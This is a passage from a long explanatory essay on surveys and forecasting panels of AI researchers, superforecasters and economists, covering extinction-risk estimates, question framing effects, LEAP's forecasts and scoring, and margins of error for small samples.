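| Advanced AI | 2.0 | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
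| Safety | 1.6 | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

The five figures add up to 12.0%. Because one answer could go into several categories, the share of respondents who mentioned at least one of these topics is at most about 12%. It could be as low as 4% if every answer in the other four categories was also coded as alignment and control.

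The team did combine categories for a different topic, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The four individual figures add up to 26.8%, so few answers mentioned more than one. If the five categories in the table overlapped to the same degree, they would cover about 11% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category. The real figure is probably lower, because an answer about humans losing control of AI and dying out would count in two of the five.

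Some answers in the five categories don't belong there. A respondent who finds AGI "interesting" hasn't said that it will kill people, and the alignment example could be about software that banks use today. Other categories probably contain some relevant answers. Clarke and colleagues counted war and deliberate misuse among the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If a respondent to the UCL survey feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, a coder would most likely have put the answer under malicious use.

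So 3% is a reasonable estimate of the share of respondents who explicitly named extinction or a similar catastrophe, but it underestimates the share whose greatest worry was that advanced AI might escape human control. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and points to the larger group worried about control or alignment. The paper's abstract gives only the 3% figure.

Combining categories would also raise the shares for other worries. Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development and criticism of tech companies add up to 13.0%. Under any reasonable grouping, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI, and more worried about how people would use AI than about losing control of it.

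### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of damaging elections through misinformation. Asked for their greatest worry, they might all name misinformation because it is likely and imminent, or all name extinction because it would be much worse. The share naming extinction would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, although their beliefs about the future would be the same in both.

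A survey that asks for probabilities avoids this problem. The best-known one is a poll of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Sarma and colleagues review its forecasts for human-level machines. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

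| Question | Respondents | Median (%) | Gave at least 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause this outcome? | 1,321 | 5 | 47 |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10 | 51 |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5 | 41 |

The median answer to the second question is twice the median for the first, which looks inconsistent. If people fail to control advanced AI and humanity dies out, AI advances have caused the extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when the question includes a cause. But the last column shows that the difference is small. The share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, which is enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because respondents favour round numbers.

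*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first question. This is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The paper also reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members who answered an adapted version of the question before a Harvard event on the subject. The wording and answer format had changed, but most of the gap probably comes from the kind of person who attends such an event.

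Almost all of the AI Impacts respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

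Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

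The UCL respondents also put malicious use and misinformation near the top, and existential risk well below them. The two surveys therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Many AI researchers give a small but far from negligible probability to extinction or something like it, but worry more about harms they can already see. The UCL results are consistent with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, which did not show that extinction is what researchers worry about most.

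### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They object that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, when their expertise is in building and studying AI. They say that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

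The first objection is a good one, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. They warn that AI experts aren't forecasting experts and that respondents' answers change with the wording. The year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and asked for dates, but 34 years away when they fixed the dates and asked for probabilities. They also cite another team's experiment, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower if they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

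The objection about diversity is weaker. Grace and colleagues show the spread of individual answers and call the disagreement striking. They also asked about misinformation, inequality, bias and other everyday harms, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. The survey can't show whether respondents would have raised extinction unprompted, and UCL's open question is better for that.

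In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, but the survey showed it was false. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to speed up or restrain a technology assumes something about its benefits and harms, and a large group of fairly well-informed people may guess better than whichever official has to decide.

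The first reason concerns what researchers believe, so it holds even if every forecast in the survey is poor. The second requires the forecasts to be somewhat accurate. Grace doesn't claim much accuracy and advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates that call for more careful study.

Grace also responds to the suspicion that people write 5% when they mean a tiny chance, arguing that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply to that suspicion, but it doesn't address the possibility that respondents had no settled estimate and chose a number that sounded low but not dismissive.

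The main weakness Grace admits is that the questions combine extinction with "severe disempowerment". Some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. Newspapers that report a 5% chance of human extinction are therefore probably overstating what the median researcher believes. AI Impacts has roughly the opposite problem to the UCL team's, since it combined in one question several outcomes that the UCL coders would have separated.

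Grace contrasts AI Impacts' 15% response rate with UCL's 4%. This is a little unfair to UCL, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only the people in the final analysis. Counting only people who finished, AI Impacts still has a much higher rate, 14% against 5.3%. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and kept the topic vague in the invitation, and its checks found little non-response bias. Grace also complained that UCL was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, but the 2026 paper now describes the arXiv list in detail.

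Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI Impacts survey, but Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder. The UCL team also had a point of view. They begin their paper by criticising AI safety for putting speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones, and end it by urging policymakers to put immediate dangers first. Their survey alone can't support that advice. If 3% of researchers name extinction first, that doesn't mean extinction deserves 3% of the attention. Karanam says the value of the answers never lay in predicting the future.

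### What a list of options does to the answers

The disagreement is partly about an old problem in survey research. In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment in *Science* on how Americans answer a question that pollsters there had used for decades, about the most important problem facing the country. They randomly divided a sample of Americans in two. One half answered in their own words. The other half heard a list of four problems that people seldom volunteered (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and could choose one or name another.

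Of the people who answered in their own words, 2.4% named any of the four answers on the list, compared with 60% of those who heard the list. The share naming public schools was 1.2% without the list and 32% with it. Explicitly inviting people to name something else made little difference to most of them, apparently because they took the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wanted.

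Leaving something off a list can have the opposite effect. Schuman and Stanley Presser had compared open and closed versions of a similar question in early 1977, during a very cold winter with fuel shortages. About one in five people named energy or food shortages when they answered in their own words. The researchers had drawn up the closed list earlier, without energy on it, and almost nobody who heard that list mentioned energy.

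The AI Impacts list of eleven scenarios probably had both effects. Respondents could add their own scenario, but only 115 of 1,345 did. More than 30% expressed substantial or extreme concern about each listed scenario, including some that might never have occurred to them, such as people struggling to find meaning in life after machines had taken almost all jobs. The extinction questions go further because they offer a single outcome and ask everyone for a number.

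The UCL team also gave respondents a closed list of harms, taken from a poll of the British public, and let them tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. Only 8.8% had named misinformation as their single greatest worry, while 4.0% had named privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud.

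Most of that drop comes from the number of answers allowed, not from the list itself. Respondents could tick several boxes, and ticked at least two and a half on average, but had to name one thing in their own words. The relative frequency of the worries is more informative. Cybercrime was about three-quarters as common as misinformation on the list, but in respondents' own words, fraud and security together were less than a quarter as common as misinformation. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of criminals, which would narrow the gap. Still, many researchers seem to agree that cybercrime is a problem when they see it on a list but seldom think of it otherwise.

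O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public picked the same top three harms, and they treat this agreement as surprising. Some of it must come from both groups having chosen from the same list of options.

A list can reveal views that an open question misses. In a second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked people about the most important national or world events or changes of the previous fifty years. Under 2% named the invention of the computer when they answered in their own words, but about 30% chose it when it was one of five options. The open question probably made people think of wars and assassinations, and they agreed that computers mattered once someone mentioned them. It's unlikely that so many people chose computers only to be polite to the interviewer.

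The UCL question could have worked in the same way. When researchers are asked what worries them about AI, they may think of the systems they use every day and the misuse they read about, rather than machines that don't exist yet. Some might choose extinction from a list but not think of it unprompted. We can't tell how many, because the survey didn't ask the same people for a probability. A future survey could ask for the greatest worry first and the probability of extinction afterwards, which would show how many of those who wrote "misinformation" also gave extinction a probability of 10% or more.

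### Newer surveys

Researchers answered the UCL survey in June and July 2024, but the paper appeared in March 2026. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were the most likely to name existential risk, so if more researchers now think AGI is inevitable, the 3% figure may be out of date.

AI Impacts has published the results of a later edition, also from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests the forecasts had again moved earlier. The project's 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, so the later edition can't have been the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's website calls it that. The site lists no edition for 2025 or 2026.

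Researchers' views may have changed since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The difference could reflect a real shift in opinion, but the questions also differed. A researcher could feel most hopeful about a slower pace and still oppose any attempt to impose one.

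## Forecasting panels that ask for written reasons

Elon, UCL and AI Impacts did not reward respondents for being right about the future, and Caviola and Saad rewarded people only for predicting one another's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks for numerical forecasts and the forecasters' written reasons for them, called rationales. It sets rules in advance for deciding how each forecast turned out, so it can later score the forecast and review the reasons.

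### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares their forecasts with the 38 outcomes known by September 2025. Four of the questions were about AI's scores on well-known tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

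| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters much more badly, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields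 the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, perhaps because people who work on a technology tend to believe in it.

Over all the resolved questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They were far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suited such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

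The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose estimates of existential risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and participants' views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions spread over several subjects are a crude test of skill, and a forecaster who underestimated AI progress on one benchmark would probably do so on the next. For now, the tournament's results give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

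### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began surveying in June 2025 and published its first results that November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years.

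To find experts, the organisers compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

| Group | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5 |
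| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0 |

The other 59 experts presumably came mostly from referrals. LEAP asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should bring in some variety of opinion.

The share of invited people who took part in LEAP is no higher than in most of the surveys above. LEAP's advantage is that its organisers know a good deal about the people who didn't reply. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. This definition was deliberately broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues therefore weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the list of people invited, and the headline results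 barely changed.

That is reassuring about effective altruism but less so about the laboratories, because counting each laboratory employee about twice only helps if those who replied think like their colleagues who didn't. One of LEAP's main findings is that the median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and the panel has too few laboratory employees, who are the people most likely to share their bosses' view.

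LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000 if they complete every survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

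This scoring rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The incentive is weaker in practice, because a forecast for 2040 can't earn anyone a prize soon. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that big prizes for the top few can tempt people to gamble on extreme numbers.

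### What happens to 1.7 million words

Participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, but experts wrote only about 460,000 of them, and the public wrote nearly two-thirds. The average expert rationale was 92 words, closer in length to a UCL answer than to an Elon essay. Superforecasters wrote longer rationales, 47% of them over 100 words, and spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the experts.

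For each question, the institute compares the rationales for high forecasts with those for low ones and publishes a list of their differences, with anonymous quotations. This is better for collecting considerations than a list of themes, because it shows which forecast each reason supports. But the summaries use words such as "many", "several" and "a few" instead of counts.

The institute also offers $200 prizes for the best rationales. Human judges and language models choose the winners by criteria that the institute keeps secret to stop people from gaming them. In the first wave, it told panellists that they were likely to win if they named an important limitation of AI that few others had mentioned but that many would accept on reflection. Most surveys give respondents no incentive to say something that others haven't.

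The prize was offered for answers to an open question about the main "cognitive limitations" of AI in 2025 and in 2030. The organisers grouped the answers into a list of limitations, including making things up, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, and the lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, they asked what percentage of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation. Gordon and Helmer's panels moved from open questions to numerical estimates in much the same way in the 1960s. Because the list came from the most common answers, a rare insight could be left out of the next questionnaire even if it won $200.

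Murphy and colleagues had to drop a carefully worded question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposite ways.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts completed the survey. The table gives their median answer and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

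| By the end of | Lowest quarter: at most (%) | Median (%) | Highest quarter: at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2030 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2040 | 30 | 60 | 81 |

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems, in November 2026, only about fourteen months after the survey closed.

The low forecasters gave several arguments. Some said these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that systems trained to match patterns could not produce, so AI would need entirely new designs first. One mathematician wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Others pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that companies had little financial reason to build AI for such work. Many cited the prize rules, which require the Clay Institute to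 wait at least two years after a solution is published before awarding the prize. In the one case so far, it took more than seven.

High forecasters most often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. High forecasters also cited AI's gold medals at the mathematical olympiad, and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof.

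The proof shows that the sceptics about AI's abilities were wrong, at least about how long it would take. But it doesn't confirm the most popular argument on the other side, because Hassabis's remark was about a problem other than the Riemann hypothesis. One forecaster who gave a high probability named the Riemann hypothesis as especially suited to AI, comparing it to the four-colour theorem, which people had proved with extensive computer checking. With hundreds of rationales and only six problems to choose from, at least one forecaster was likely to name it.

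The argument from the prize rules still holds, and those rules may determine the forecasters' scores. LEAP's question requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must then agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. If the Clay Institute says nothing until its two-year waiting period ends, the correct answer for 2027 will be "no", even though the proof already exists. The answer for 2030 will depend on how quickly a journal publishes the proof and mathematicians accept it.

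Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, explains this reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A panellist who gave 2% for 2027 because AI lacked creativity would get the same score for that date, 0.0004 if the answer is "no". Only their rationales show that Mayland doubted how soon the institute would recognise a proof, while the panellist doubted that AI could find one. If the answer for 2040 is "yes", Mayland will score 0.04, the median expert 0.16 and someone who gave 30% will score 0.49, but readers should be able to distinguish between these forecasters sooner than that.

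Mayland also thought that some forecasters might be interpreting "substantially assist" more loosely than others. The rationales confirm that people with high forecasts tended to count any real speedup of human work, while people with low forecasts used the stricter official wording. Some of the gap between 30% and 81% therefore came from different interpretations of the wording, as happened when Gordon and Helmer's panel disagreed over machines that "comprehend" intelligence tests.

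### The later waves

Several of LEAP's short-range forecasts about AI have already turned out too low. In the fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A five-year forecast should not be reached within a few weeks, even on a set that, as a reader pointed out, had only 15 problems, each worth nearly seven percentage points.

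The testing organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked experts to forecast this measure. The best model could then do 90-minute software tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

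Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says forecasters in another exercise overshot, and advises them not to change their minds much because of it.

The eighth wave was also the first to repeat a question from the previous summer, which asked how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but they can't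 come from a change in who was asked, as a shift between two Elon surveys can. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The median expert also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

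The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% overall chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the second probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), some time between 2050 and 2065. Both calculations are approximate because they combine medians. All these forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by six months.

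The rationales sometimes change how a median should be read. In the fifth wave, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033) did. The institute's blog post called them the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them had written that an early win would mean little. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this reading. But the full LEAP report contained the same reservations, while the blog post mentioned only that people debated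 how significant the achievement would be.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that, by 2100, AI will have caused the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The probability was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In their rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one. Carlsmith's reviewers had split over the same question five years earlier, which suggests that it is a real crux and not an accident of who reviewed one report.

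### What the economists' reasons add

The institute used a similar design to study the American economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave respondents slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030 and asked how likely each was. They also asked for economic forecasts, first without any assumption about AI and then under each scenario.

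On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the 1.7% to 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect.

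From the medians alone, it looks as if the economists either hadn't thought through the scenarios or didn't believe them. Their rationales, which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), describes, give better explanations:

- Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and AI may too.
- AI can't speed up an industry much while some essential step still needs people.
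- Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- An ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and political instability may cancel out part of the gain.

These reasons have different implications even when they lead to the same number. One economist might expect AI to add half a percentage point to growth of 2%, while another expects it to add one and a half points but ageing and trade wars to take one away. Both would forecast 2.5%. If immigration recovered or the trade wars ended, only the second would have reason to raise the forecast. The median and spread of answers don't show this difference.

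Among the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030, some based their forecasts on scientific breakthroughs. Others doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful statistic, either because it is unclear how GDP would count an economy in outer space or because the United States might not exist. The doubters' numbers are hardly forecasts of growth, but they are included in the average like any others.

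For the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% range from 1.0% to 7.0%. In their rationales, forecasters mentioned war, social collapse and large numbers of people leaving work, as well as abundance. So the moderate-looking 3.5% is partly a compromise between very good and very bad futures.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about the long run was over what capable AI would do to the economy, not how fast AI would improve. This suggests that better forecasts of AI's abilities wouldn't settle the argument. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists who accept the rapid scenario may still expect very different AI systems in 2050. The calculation may count that as a disagreement about economics.

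### The dispute over the three scenarios

LEAP had used almost the same scenarios in its first wave. Within days of publication, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, makes songs as good as a major record label's, and loads dishwashers in some homes. Panellists could not choose a scenario in which AI stayed at its 2025 level, and Bouchard thought that this could push their answers upwards.

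Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, replied in a personal capacity that panellists had to choose the best-matching scenario, so anyone expecting stagnation could choose the slow one. Some panellists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy said that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and pointed to other LEAP questions covering a wider range of outcomes. Murphy agreed that the paper should mention "best matching" when reporting the results.

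Bouchard correctly answered that none of this rules out an effect on people's answers. Measuring that effect would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question. The complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious looks weaker now, at least for programming. METR found in May 2026 that AI succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, so it is probably not far from completing half of eight-hour tasks.

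Bouchard's other, more serious criticism was that LEAP had treated predicted vote shares as probabilities. It had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance that it would happen. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid, would enter 20% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance.

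Murphy defended the method by saying that the institute can score a predicted vote share and so pay people for accuracy. This is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answer as a probability. After the blogger titotal also raised the point, the institute changed the wording in its paper and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

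The economists' study avoided this problem by asking for probabilities directly. Its AI experts gave a 62% chance to moderate or rapid progress, while LEAP's experts had expected 72% of the panel to choose one of the two. The studies surveyed different people at different times, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording, but it is a reason not to treat the two sets of figures as interchangeable.

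### Do better reasons go with better forecasts?

*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* (2024) argues that forecasting contests waste most of the reasons and models behind forecasts, though these are often worth more than the final numbers. The essay also presents a forecasting system built around such reasons. If the reasons are often worth more than the numbers, it would help to know which ones to trust before the outcome is known.

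In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse rationales from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations and tried to reconcile them, and more often compared the event with similar past events. Training and teamwork, which make forecasters more accurate, also made their rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

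That evidence is about groups of forecasters, so a rationale with these features may still come with an inaccurate forecast. The tournaments also dealt with geopolitics, where the past is often a good guide. On the Millennium Prize question, most of the people who looked at past cases gave low forecasts. They noted that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. That rate is relevant, but it came from a period when AI could contribute little to such work. Many of the people who gave high forecasts ignored the past rate, which made their rationales weaker by the standards of the geopolitical tournaments.

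Length and effort are no safer as signs of accuracy on AI. LEAP's superforecasters write longer rationales than its experts and spend twice as long on each survey, but in the 2022 tournament superforecasters gave less than half as much probability as the experts to the AI results that occurred. (The panels are different, so this is only suggestive.)

Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores for 832 members of the public on 24 earlier questions about matters such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half did not consistently expect either faster or slower AI progress, and the correlations between the scores and people's AI forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27.

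Rationales may be more useful for deciding what a correct forecast is evidence for. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But it notes that someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, and the company Mechanize. A high benchmark score supports the view that human-level AI will arrive before 2030 only if benchmarks are a sign of general progress, and a Brier score can't test whether they are.

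## What small and self-selected samples can show

Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds had 67 respondents, while 3,718 researchers answered the open question from University College London (UCL). Sixty-seven people are too few to estimate a percentage precisely, but they will probably raise most of the common arguments. Neither number shows whether the people who answered think like those who didn't, and for percentages this usually matters more than sample size.

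### Margins of error

If an organiser picks experts at random and all of them answer, the share who hold some view will still differ by chance from the share among all experts. The margin of error describes how large this difference is likely to be. In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the sample's share lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true share, *p*, where *n* is the number of people in the sample. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters usually quote that maximum. For 67 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25/67) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points in either direction. For 3,718 people it is 1.6 points.

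If 60% of 67 randomly chosen experts held a view, the true share among all experts could easily be 50% or 70%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, in this case 268. The margin is much wider for subgroups. The digital minds survey had 18 AI specialists, and a random sample of that size has a margin of plus or minus 23 percentage points.

If seven forecasters are chosen at random, the median forecast of all forecasters very probably lies between the lowest and highest of their seven answers. Each of the seven is equally likely to fall above or below that median, so the chance that all seven fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 1.6%. The range between the lowest and highest answers may be wide, however.

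All these figures assume a random sample of respondents, which none of the expert surveys above had. The UCL team came close by inviting people at random, but about 96% of those invited are missing from the results, and they aren't missing at random. A margin of 1.6 points would be calculated correctly, but it would cover only the error from random sampling, not any error from who chose to reply.

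### Hearing a rare argument at least once

An organiser collecting considerations needs only one person to raise each of them. If a share *p* of experts hold a view, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen experts holds it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a view that 5% hold and a sample of 67, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>67</sup>, or about 97%.

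The table gives the percentage chance that at least one person mentions a view. Its rows correspond to the seven forecasters in the digital minds survey, McLean's 17 interviews, all 67 digital minds respondents, and the 251 people who wrote an answer in Elon's latest survey. The first three columns of results assume that everyone who holds the view mentions it.

| Random respondents | 20% hold it | 5% hold it | 1% hold it | 5% hold it, but only 30% of them write it down |
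|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79 | 30 | 7 | 10 |
| 17 | 98 | 58 | 16 | 23 |
| 67 | over 99.9 | 97 | 49 | 64 |
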